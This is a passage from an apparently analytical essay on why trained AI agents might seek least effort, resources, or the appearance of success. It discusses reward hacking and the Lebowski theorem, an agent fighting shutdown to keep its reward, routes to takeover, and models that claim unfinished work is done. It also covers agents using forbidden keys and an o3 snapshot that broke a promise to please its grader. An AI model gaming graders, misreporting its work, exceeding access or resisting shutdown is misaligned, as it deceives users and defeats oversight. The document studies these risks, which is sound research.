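The last step in the essay's argument is that an agent with world-scale goals would lose out to one that focuses on its current task. Ngo and Bales, however, think that training will ingrain general goals most strongly. Training can reinforce the goal of cutting down trees in any environment that has trees, but it can reinforce the goal of cutting down one particular tree only where that tree is present. They say the same about time. An agent could learn the goal of playing Go well for the next five minutes, but the more general goal of playing Go well applies equally over minutes and years.

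titotal replies that the general goal lasts only until the agent cuts down the wrong tree. If it fells one in George's backyard, George sues the company, and from then on any desire to cut trees there counts against the model. The agent could try to do it secretly, but this takes cunning, risk and resources. An agent that has simply learned to leave George's trees alone avoids all these costs. Similarly, an agent that wants to be the best Go player in ten thousand years will spend its resources on working out how to turn Jupiter into computing hardware. It will lose to an agent that thinks about the next move and tells its owners how wonderful they are.

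The Go example assumes that the ambitious agent plans its future during the game. It could instead postpone that planning and play as well as possible now, because good play would persuade people to deploy it. But as Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs*, a schemer, meaning an agent that behaves well in order to gain power later, still has to work out that it should do so and keep checking whether it's time to stop. An agent that just wants reward in the current episode doesn't need this extra reasoning, and one that values the task for its own sake doesn't even need to think about how training works. Carlsmith suggests that the extra reasoning could make training less likely to produce schemers, especially if training leaves little slack.

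How much the extra tokens used for long-term planning matter depends on the reward. If an agent has 100,000 tokens, needs 20,000 to win, and is rewarded only for winning, it can use another 500 on its long-term plans without lowering its reward. If the reward penalizes every token, those plans lower the agent's reward in every episode, and training might gradually remove them. titotal's claim that narrower agents outcompete more ambitious ones is therefore much stronger when training penalizes thinking.

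*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives further reasons to expect broadly-scoped goals, meaning goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A learning process that favors simple solutions could produce the goal "follow instructions" rather than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", because the first may be simpler to represent. Developers may also train agents directly on long tasks, such as scientific research or running a large organization. Because many real tasks require resources, training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring resources until doing so became a goal in itself.

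These arguments concern different kinds of breadth. Following instructions in French extends a behavior to a new language, but it doesn't involve planning for next year. The argument from generality can also support the least-effort view. "Do only what will pass" applies wherever someone scores the work, including environments without trees, so it's at least as general as cutting down trees. An agent with this habit would apply it to a very wide range of tasks, but over a very short time horizon.

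In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says that short-term goals might help limit power-seeking, because an agent on a tight schedule has less to gain from deception or hoarding that would only benefit it later, and is more likely to give up power after using it. But he also says that people want AI for long-term work such as running factories and companies, and that training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce agents that care about the longer term.

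*Scheming AIs* describes a way to meet some of this demand without such agents. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year, and can recognize a good next step but can't come up with one. They could reward an AI for each step it suggests. The AI would then help carry out a year-long plan while caring only about the reward for its latest suggestion. This works only if people can tell good steps from bad ones; otherwise they will get plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith also thinks developers may well train agents with long-term goals anyway.

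titotal answers the argument from demand by distinguishing a broad goal from one so broad that an agent would have to conquer the world to achieve it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, again separates wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity. The distinction works well against predictions of extinction, but it does much less to show that agents will be content with what they have.

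### The Lebowski theorem

A shorter argument for the least-effort view started as a joke. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function", and named this the Lebowski theorem after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* explains that Bach was responding to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Such an AI could avoid that work by changing its reward function, which scores how well it's doing. The same page quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which intelligent machines compare the work of doing a task with the work of getting out of it. Some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

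Whether an agent avoids the "harder" route depends on what it wants. If it cares only about the total reward, and both routes bring the same total, it has no reason to prefer the easier one. Difficulty matters if effort itself counts against a route, or if the hard route is more likely to fail. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of completing its task and a 95% chance of successfully altering its score should alter the score. In this form the theorem is about risk, so it applies even to an agent that doesn't mind hard work.

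The theorem also assumes that the agent wants the reward signal itself. Consider again the robot that collects cans, and suppose that a counter in its bin supplies its reward. A robot that seeks reward looks for the policy π that maximizes

$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \mid \pi\right]$

where $r_t$ is whatever number comes from the counter at step t. Jamming the counter so that it always gives a high number is an excellent policy by this standard. A robot that cares about cans instead maximizes

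$\mathbb{E}\left[U(s) \mid \pi\right]$

where s is the state of the world and U is the robot's present way of valuing it, which gives more to worlds with more cans in the bin. Jamming the counter leaves the cans on the floor, so it gains nothing. Rewriting U to give every world the highest value wouldn't help either, because the robot would use its present U to decide whether to make the change.

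A defender of the theorem can ask where a robot trained on the counter would get a goal about cans. During training, the counter always matched the number of cans, so the robot's behavior fits either goal. The defender can also argue that if an AI understands its task well enough to reject every way of cheating, it should be easy to give it safe goals. But to reject cheating, the robot only has to recognize its own goal, which may not be the one its designers intended.

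A weaker version of the theorem survives this objection. An agent with a goal about something in the world might still choose the easiest route that counts as success by its own standard. If a robot's goal is to put cans in the bin as many times as possible, it could tip them out and put them back in. This would achieve its goal without tampering with the counter. This is ordinary reward hacking, and it doesn't always save effort, since repeatedly emptying and refilling a bin also takes work.

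### Keeping the reward coming

An agent that wants only its reward signal may still have a lot to do after hacking that signal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the best policy for a sufficiently capable agent of this kind, which is to take over the world, neutralize anyone who could threaten its control, and then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime.

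Suppose the robot gets one point a day by jamming the counter, and people will notice and switch it off after ten days, leaving it with ten points. If it spends those ten days trying to stop them, it earns nothing during that time, but a 5% chance of a thousand more days at one point each is worth 50 points on average. It should make the attempt unless the effort itself subtracts more than 40 points. The robot could also alter its forecasts so that they always predicted its survival, but according to its present forecasts people would still switch it off. The Lebowski theorem leaves out this incentive to prevent shutdown because it assumes the robot has nothing left to do once it has hacked its reward.

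A robot that values only today's reward would tamper with its reward counter and do nothing more. Cohen and colleagues use this fact to design an agent that is an exception to instrumental convergence. They place a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, after it has received all its reward for the episode, so it gains nothing from power outside the room.

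"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" describes an agent that is sealed in a room with its human operator and seeks reward only within the current episode, which ends when the door opens. The paper proves that this agent eventually earns reward at a human level or better and, with high probability, stops having ambitions outside the room. The proof assumes that world models that would give the agent such ambitions take up more memory than an accurate model that would not. The agent must also penalize memory use heavily enough to rule those models out, and the algorithm would need far too much computing power to run. Agents in actual use usually have tools that let them act on outside systems before anyone scores their work, so gaining outside power can bring them reward within the episode.

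Cohen and colleagues also admit that their agent has an incentive to offer a convincing solution, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is. They consider this failure tolerable because people could discover it and try again. This behavior closely matches what titotal predicts, but Cohen and colleagues derive it from reward maximization, without assuming that the agent dislikes working.

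### How much power a lazy agent would want

titotal doesn't expect lazy agents to leave power alone. A lazy office worker may accumulate power through office politics to protect a job, and titotal can imagine an AI that puts aside money, hires followers to protect it and keep the positive feedback coming, and uses threats to stop people from interfering. This is resource acquisition in the strict sense, and much of it would outlast any single task. An agent can evidently do as little as possible of the work people give it and still work hard to protect its position.

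In the essay, titotal argues that an AI would need only enough power to make people prefer tolerating it to destroying it. Conquering the world is extremely difficult and dangerous, and an AI that developers have always trained to please people might become averse to plans that would anger all of them. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe would keep seeking power, because any remaining threat lowers its expected reward.

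Aversion to effort can explain this difference. Once an agent is very likely to keep its reward, it may decide that removing the last few threats isn't worth the effort. An agent with no such aversion will keep removing threats for any gain, however small, unless the attempt itself is too risky. So titotal's limit is more likely to hold if training makes agents averse to effort in general. A habit of skipping work that nobody checks wouldn't be enough, because an agent could have that habit and still work as hard as it can to protect its reward.

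## The case that agents pursue the appearance of success

According to the apparent-success view, training strengthens whatever behavior made earlier attempts look successful to the person or program scoring them. On some tasks that behavior was stopping early, and on others it was using a password the agent happened to find. On this view, training doesn't give the agent a fixed preference about effort or resources.

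### Greenblatt's account

In an essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) describes models that stop early and say they have finished. He calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking. An agent with this tendency tries to appear to have performed well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Greenblatt presents this as speculation, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually large and difficult projects. Both of these Anthropic models now have successors.

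He mainly blames the way developers score tasks whose results neither a program nor a quick human look can reliably grade. Suppose an agent has to check 200 invoices, and a grader reads only its report. The grader gives 1 point if the agent reports checking all 200 and 0.2 if it admits it stopped at 40. Falsely claiming all 200 then earns as much as doing the work, and five times as much as the admission. Training on this score can't favor the real work over the false claim, but it will discourage the admission. A grader that repeated the checks could give the false claim no points.

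The models that Greenblatt used tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong, and he guesses that training had rewarded them for leaving out likely failures without mentioning it. This differs from saving effort, because an agent minimizing work would drop the longest part it could skip without penalty, whereas an agent avoiding visible failure might drop a short, tricky test and spend hours on a long but safe write-up.

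Greenblatt doubts that a single aim explains all of this. He thinks a large share of the behavior, perhaps most, comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, which he compares to subconscious drives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this process more precisely. A pattern of thought spreads to the extent that the behavior it produces causes the pattern to be selected, and patterns that were more likely to begin with have an advantage. A motivation can be as small as "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket". An agent could therefore have one habit of writing only tests it is sure to pass and another of relabeling unfinished parts as future work, without any overall aim of looking good. When Greenblatt asked the models directly, they usually admitted that work was unfinished. This fits a bundle of habits better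 than a single aim, because an agent set on seeming successful would have had a reason to deny it.

The same account might explain what Anthropic calls overeagerness. On difficult tasks, models sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, change settings without permission, delete files or cross security boundaries. Greenblatt thinks this is related to overselling or has a similar cause. A grader that sees only the finished result can't tell that part of the work is missing or that the agent used someone else's key. But Greenblatt has seen fairly little overeagerness himself and relies partly on other people's reports. He also thinks that models barely try on conceptual and writing tasks for reasons partly separate from apparent-success-seeking.

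### How training can spread a by-product

For effort and acquisition to be by-products, training must be able to increase a behavior that the reward doesn't mention. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$

Here, s is how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that attempt, scaled to average 1. The left side is the change in the trait's average level. The trait becomes more common if the attempts that show it also tend to score well, whatever the reason.

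One of the experiments used a very simple policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward, but the experimenters could make it correlate positively or negatively with quality. With the same reward function throughout, traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

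Stopping early could spread in this way if longer attempts contain more visible mistakes, even if nobody rewards brevity. Using stray credentials could spread on tasks where attempts that use them finish more often. Both depend on the mix of tasks and the grader, so the same training method could produce cautious agents at one company and overeager agents at another.

How fast a behavior spreads also depends on how common it already is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a widely used RL method, which can be written as

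$\Delta\theta = k \cdot p \cdot \bar{A}$

The left side is how much one batch of training raises the logarithm of the weight the model gives a behavior. On the right, p is the share of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is how far those attempts score above their group's average, and k is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose an agent oversells its work in 20% of attempts, with Ā = 0.5, and uses a forbidden key in 0.1% of attempts, with Ā = 1. Each use of the key raises the score more, but overselling initially grows 100 times as fast because it is much more frequent. This could be why overselling is the more familiar problem, though nobody has measured these two rates.

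### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model tries to work out what the grader rewards and acts on its conclusion. This helps on almost any task, while relabeling unfinished work helps only on tasks that involve a report. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, will favor strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

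Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. If they come from ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them could gain from about 100 attempts. If they come from 1,000 environments, each such trick gains from one attempt, while reward-seeking could gain from all of them. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, a large enough variety of environments lets reward-seeking win out even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

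Doing the task properly also works in every environment. Varied training environments can explain why reward-seeking would beat narrow tricks, but it would beat honest work only if graders sometimes reward the wrong thing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do as well as possible in training, and cautions that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that it may exploit the scoring. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, so a model with good motives can score almost as well as one that seeks reward.

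### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its users behave identically as long as both parties want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs about who wants what. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world. In one version of this world, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. In the other version, the preferences are the other way round. They trained one copy of the model on each version, had both copies write code, and calculated

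$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$

R is the share of attempts that show some feature f, such as single quotation marks. In the first term, the copy has learned that the grader G prefers f and the other party D doesn't. In the second, it has learned the opposite. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The main comparison uses a logarithmic version of the gap, which works better for shares close to 0 or 1.

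The documents had to describe what both the grader and users preferred, because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model that saw them there might recognize a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which party each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points on short Python tasks. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

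Højmark and colleagues then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late snapshots sided with the grader more than the early ones, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on a set of longer programming exercises.

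Quotation marks are harmless, so another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. The early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Before seeing any of the documents, the late snapshot had broken the promise at a rate close to 87%, so most of the change came from learning that honesty would earn reward. A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

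This experiment is better evidence for the apparent-success view than anecdotes about lazy and overeager agents. The forbidden tool was available in both conditions, and whether the model used it depended largely on what the model had learned about the grader. An agent that wanted access for its own sake should have used the tool either way. The result is weaker evidence against the least-effort view, because an agent that does the least work for its reward must still do whatever earns that reward.

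Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. After gpt-oss-120b learned in training to exploit its tests, the average gap in the grader's favor on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the main finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect didn't appear, so RL with a program as grader doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, as the prediction about variety would suggest, but one comparison between two different models can't show that.

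Reward-seeking is also narrower than the pursuit of apparent success that Greenblatt describes. A reward-seeker has no grader's judgment to pursue when nothing is scoring it, but an agent that seeks apparent success may still try to impress whoever reads its report.

### From looking successful to taking control

So far, none of this requires an agent to care about anything after its task ends. Greenblatt's route to takeover, in an appendix mostly by Alex Mallen, depends on training that makes the agent care about later outcomes. Companies may try to fix sloppy work by training models on real jobs, where the score can depend on what people find out much later. A model might then learn to care about whether anyone ever discovers its shortcuts, or whether it can tamper with the code that trains it. A convincing report may be enough to look successful for an afternoon, but keeping that up for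 a year could require lasting access to the systems that reviewers rely on. A sufficiently capable AI might find that taking over is the most reliable way to keep looking successful.

Other AIs might report what was happening if developers had trained them to, but Greenblatt doubts that people who saw the danger would necessarily be able to remove it. He also describes a less direct route, in which companies reject training methods that produce visibly bad behavior in use. This favors models that exploit training but behave well elsewhere, such as schemers, which behave well in order to gain power later.

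Greenblatt doesn't think current models have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage work on purpose, and he hasn't seen their drives lead to arbitrarily extreme behavior. He thinks it more likely that, around the time AI fully automates AI research, the main problem will be very capable systems that do poor work and make it look good. If a model's drives are a kludge, as he suggests, they also lead less directly to takeover. There is no reason for a habit of relabeling unfinished work to grow into a plan to control the reviewers. Training would first have to replace many such habits with a broader aim, or strengthen an aim that was already among them.

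### Failures that aim at nothing

Agents may also fail on long tasks without pursuing any goal, including the appearance of success. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of losing track of the task at each step and never recovers, it has only a 37% chance of still being on track after 200 steps. Once it loses track, it might stop, repeat itself or delete the wrong file, and an observer could mistake any of these for evidence of a motive.

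*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this idea by running models repeatedly on the same task and splitting their error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains on average over all the runs, and variance is the scatter between runs. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$\text{incoherence} = \dfrac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$

Across the tasks and models in one study, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. This counts against any account that attributes failures on long tasks to steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

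High incoherence doesn't rule out a motive, however. Suppose an agent always checks 120 invoices and then reports how many it checked. If it reports 200 every time, its error is always 80 too many and its incoherence is 0. If it reports 200 half the time and 40 the other half, the errors average to zero and its incoherence is 1. If it reports 200 half the time and the correct 120 the other half, every error makes the agent look better than it was, but its incoherence is still 1/2 because the squared bias and the variance are both 1,600.

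It therefore matters whether the errors favor the model, as well as how much they vary. Random mistakes should sometimes make good work look bad, but Greenblatt almost never saw a model say it might have done a bad job. The models confidently claimed success or blamed something outside their control. Both accounts could still be right about different parts of the same job, if an agent loses track at random and has also learned to describe the outcome favorably.

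### Easy, hard-to-check and impossible tasks

A tester can make more definite predictions from the claim that agents pursue the appearance of success once they know how well the grader can check the work. Without that knowledge, the claim could seem to fit anything an agent does, because it covers both stopping early and breaking rules.

| Account | Easy to check | Hard to check | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
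| Expansion | Does the task, and takes extra resources if they would help later | Does the same, with more freedom to hide what it takes | Looks for more access, computing power or help, and keeps it |
| Least effort | Does the cheapest work that passes | Does very little and ends the task | Gives up early, and admits failure if that costs nothing |
| Apparent success | Works as hard as the check requires, or cheats the check | Polishes the report and skips parts that might visibly fail | Fakes a result or breaks rules, unless admitting failure scored well in training |
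| Incoherence | Mostly succeeds, with scattered mistakes | Makes mistakes that vary between runs and don't consistently flatter it | Behaves differently each time, and may stop, loop or cause damage |

Easy-to-check tasks are the least useful for telling the accounts apart, because a good check makes several kinds of agent do the same work. Impossible tasks are more useful, especially if the tester also changes how well the agent believes an honest admission of failure will score. An agent that seeks apparent success should switch from faking results to admitting failure once it believes that admissions score well. Similarly, the late o3 snapshot mostly kept its promise after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The change should have little effect on an agent whose failures are random, or on one that already admits failure because that is the quickest way to finish. An agent that wants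 resources for later might give the honest answer and still keep the access.

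## Which training pressures reduce effort and which reward persistence

An agent facing an impossible task has a reason to give up early only if training penalizes further work. Developers set that penalty, sometimes deliberately and sometimes through details of the training code that they never thought of as rewards.

Because training compares attempts at the same task, even a small penalty per step gives the shorter of two successful attempts a higher score. Whatever the agent did to finish sooner then becomes more common.

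### When an extra step is worth taking

Suppose each step gives an agent a one in ten chance of solving a task that it hasn't yet solved. After n steps it has solved the task with probability 1 − 0.9^n. The agent can't see whether it has succeeded, so it has to choose when to stop without knowing. It earns 1 if the task turns out to be solved, and each step costs k. Its expected return is

$1 - 0.9^n - kn$

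The first step adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and each later step adds 10% less than the one before it. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the 22nd step is the last one worth taking, so the agent stops there with a 90% chance of having solved the task. With a penalty of 0.03, it stops after 12 steps with a 72% chance. With no penalty, it never stops, because every step still raises the chance of success slightly.

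An agent that could see whether it had succeeded would keep going until it solved the task, which takes ten steps on average. Under either step penalty, another step would always be worth taking because it has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1. Stopping early in this example therefore comes from uncertainty as well as the penalty. Giving an agent a reliable way to check its own work would make it more persistent on hard tasks and less wasteful on easy ones.

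A trained agent doesn't do this arithmetic. Training would move it toward 22 steps because attempts of about that length score best on average.

The example may also help explain how effort settings behave. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* describes them as a fixed multiplier on computation rather than a budget that the model fits to the task. Turning up the setting resembles lowering the penalty per step from 0.03 to 0.01, after which the agent takes 22 steps on every task, including those it solved on the third step. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Some of the extra work was checking, as on terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, where the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

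### Discounts and step costs

A discount multiplies the final reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step the agent takes. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with the reward

$R = \gamma^{K} r_e + r_f$

Here K is the number of reasoning tokens, γ is the discount factor, and r_e is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term, r_f, rewards correct formatting and is not discounted. In this setting, a mild discount is equivalent to a small penalty per step. In the stopping example, a discount factor of 0.99 with no other penalty makes the agent stop after 23 steps, almost the same as with a penalty of 0.01 per step.

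They proved that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the shortest of those most likely to give a correct answer. For example, suppose one policy takes three steps and is always right, while another takes two and is right 90% of the time. If the discount applies to every step after the first, the first policy earns γ² and the second earns 0.9γ, so the first earns more when γ is above 0.9. Below that, the agent earns more with the shorter, less accurate policy.

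The proof assumes a limited number of steps and a finite set of policies. Without a limit on steps, no discount is safe in the stopping example, because every extra step raises the chance of success and any discount makes the agent give up some of that gain. How much accuracy is lost to a discount therefore depends on whether the last few steps still help.

Discounting shortened one Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems with almost no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, its average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. On a harder set, the average fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. For each model, the researchers picked the discount that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, so these results show what a well-chosen discount can do, and a typical one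 may do worse.

Stronger discounts lowered accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a policy that changes too fast can collapse, meaning it learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. To prevent this, they added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The models sometimes left out formatting the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

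### Length penalties

A length penalty subtracts from a model's reward for every token it generates. In the standard version described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of ℓ tokens receives a reward of 1 − λℓ, where λ is a small number, and a wrong answer receives 0 whatever its length. Developers can also penalize every token whether or not the answer is right. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested that version on a small Llama model with a penalty of 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average GSM8K answer had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

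The optimization had worked correctly. Under the penalty's formula, the average score of those answers rose from about 0.15 to about 0.21, because the gain from using fewer tokens outweighed the loss from lower accuracy.

The two versions also create different incentives on problems the model can't solve. If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, a wrong answer scores 0 whether it takes ten tokens or ten thousand, so the model gains nothing by giving up. If the penalty applies to every answer, the model does best to stop at once. At a penalty of 0.005 per token, an attempt that needs 100 tokens is worth making only if its chance of success is above 50%. The least-effort view's prediction that agents abandon impossible tasks early fits the second version much better than the first.

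Neither version distinguishes a concise answer from a careless one. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, points out that a short response may mean the user's intent was obvious or the model guessed a popular query without using the input. As training with a fixed penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its suggestions relevant without reasoning. Setting a target length doesn't solve the problem either, since a model can reach the target by repeating itself.

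*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length rewards, which are meant to shorten output, could produce longer output and repetitive loops when applied directly. It also found that the length of reasoning mostly affects accuracy on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. On those questions, a uniform length penalty can remove reasoning the model needed to answer correctly.

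Developers have a motive to use such penalties anyway. Bengio told Nolan that companies train models to solve problems without using too much compute, for economic reasons, and that this implicit goal can conflict with what users ask for. In the same article, Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, described a series of overcorrections. He said human graders favored long answers because they looked thorough, so models learned to write more. Long answers cost more, so developers pushed for concision, and when they pushed too far, the models did less than users had asked without saying so. Anthropic attributed complaints that its coding agent had become lazy partly to an attempt to make it more concise. Bengio and Singhal offer no measurements, but the small-model experiments show that the mechanism they describe is real.

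### Running out of room

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and developers often set a lower limit during training. An attempt that hits the limit before giving its answer normally counts as a failure. Long attempts hit it more often, so training makes them less likely even if developers don't penalize length directly.

Some developers leave these unfinished attempts out of training instead of counting them as failures. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared the two approaches with a limit of 20,000 tokens, and models trained without the unfinished attempts tended to write longer responses. We would expect this if counting them as failures discouraged long responses.

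The stopping example shows how strong this pressure can be. If steps carry no penalty, but the agent doesn't know where its limit is and each step has a 2% risk of hitting it and losing everything, the agent stops after 17 steps. Without that risk, it would go on forever.

Something similar may happen in deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI lab Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of context, even with plenty left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". A learned tendency to avoid the limit would explain it, but Cognition was observing a finished model, so its reports don't establish what in training caused the behavior.

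A turn limit can also make an agent appear to put in little effort. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a small search agent that kept failing questions requiring several searches, because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points, without teaching the agent any new skill.

### Graders that miss omissions

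Suppose the grader in the stopping example passes half of all failed work. Each extra step is then worth half as much, because half of the failures it would prevent would pass anyway. At a cost of 0.01 per step, the agent stops after 16 steps instead of 22. Its chance of having solved the task falls from 90% to 81%, but the grader passes 91% of its attempts, slightly more than a perfect grader would pass after 22 steps. A developer who looked only at the pass rate and the cost would conclude that the agent had improved.

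If there is no penalty for taking steps, the lenient grader doesn't change the best policy, because each extra step still slightly raises the chance of passing. Lenient grading makes this agent stop early only by magnifying the effect of an existing penalty. If the grader passes everything, even the smallest penalty makes doing nothing the best policy.

Real grading schemes can fail to measure whole categories of work. Verma notes that if agents are scored only on correct answers, one that answers from memory earns the same score as one that searches for evidence, provided it is right as often. To reward searching, Verma added a bonus for answers that matched the retrieved text and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches, all of which applied whether or not the answer was right. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions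 fell from about 27% to 20%, while the training score kept rising.

The fix was to multiply the bonuses and penalties by a number that is zero when the answer is completely wrong and grows as the answer gets closer to the right one. The agent could then no longer collect points for looking diligent while being wrong. But this also removes the penalty for searching when the answer is completely wrong, so the agent has less reason to give up on questions it can't answer. Limiting the length penalty to successful answers likewise protects accuracy and removes an incentive to quit.

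### Pressures toward more work

A good deal of evidence supports Singhal's observation that graders prefer long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies showing that longer answers are over-represented among the answers people prefer, and that preference training greatly amplifies a slight initial skew. People may partly prefer longer answers because they are better. In the comparisons that *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected, people chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, but the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so we can't tell from their choices whether they preferred quality or length.

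When human annotators in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) rated two answers as equal and an AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The bias varied between judges, and two favored long answers slightly less than people did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness, while recent ones can overcorrect and penalize it. So replacing the grader can change whether training rewards or penalizes wordiness.

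A grader's preference for long reports affects how much an agent writes more than how much work it does. An agent that has checked 40 of 200 invoices can write six pages about them, and a grader who likes long reports will give it credit for the length. An agent trained with both this preference and a compute penalty could therefore learn to write more and check less.

Rewarding only finished results is a more direct incentive to keep working. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 0.004 for the effort of checking each invoice, and a reward of 1 for checking all 200 but nothing for fewer. After 150 invoices, checking the remaining 50 adds a penalty of 0.2 but earns the full reward of 1, so the agent should finish. If the grader instead gives 0.9 for 150 invoices, the last 50 add only 0.1 in reward for the same 0.2 penalty, so the agent should stop. Partial credit makes hard tasks easier to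 learn, but it can also make stopping early the better choice.

When training doesn't penalize extra steps, agents sometimes take far more than they need. Verma's agent made many redundant searches when correctness was its only reward, and its accuracy didn't improve. Verma suggests that because an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, the agent learns to search more unless something discourages it. A test that removed only the search penalty was unfinished, so the missing penalty may not be the whole cause. *BranPO* (2026) reports that its agents' searches also increased rapidly when developers stopped masking out redundant steps during training.

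### Length bias inside the algorithm

Training code can favor short or long attempts even if the reward ignores length. The best-documented case is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. For each question it samples a group of responses and gives response i the advantage

$\hat{A}_i = \dfrac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$

where R_i is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. GRPO then divides each response's contribution by its length, so every token becomes more or less likely by an amount proportional to Â_i/|o_i|, where |o_i| is the number of tokens.

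Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that dividing by answer length teaches the model to write shorter answers when it's right and longer ones when it's wrong. If a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer are both correct, each token in the shorter one is reinforced four times as strongly. If both are wrong, each token in the longer one is penalized a quarter as strongly. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it.

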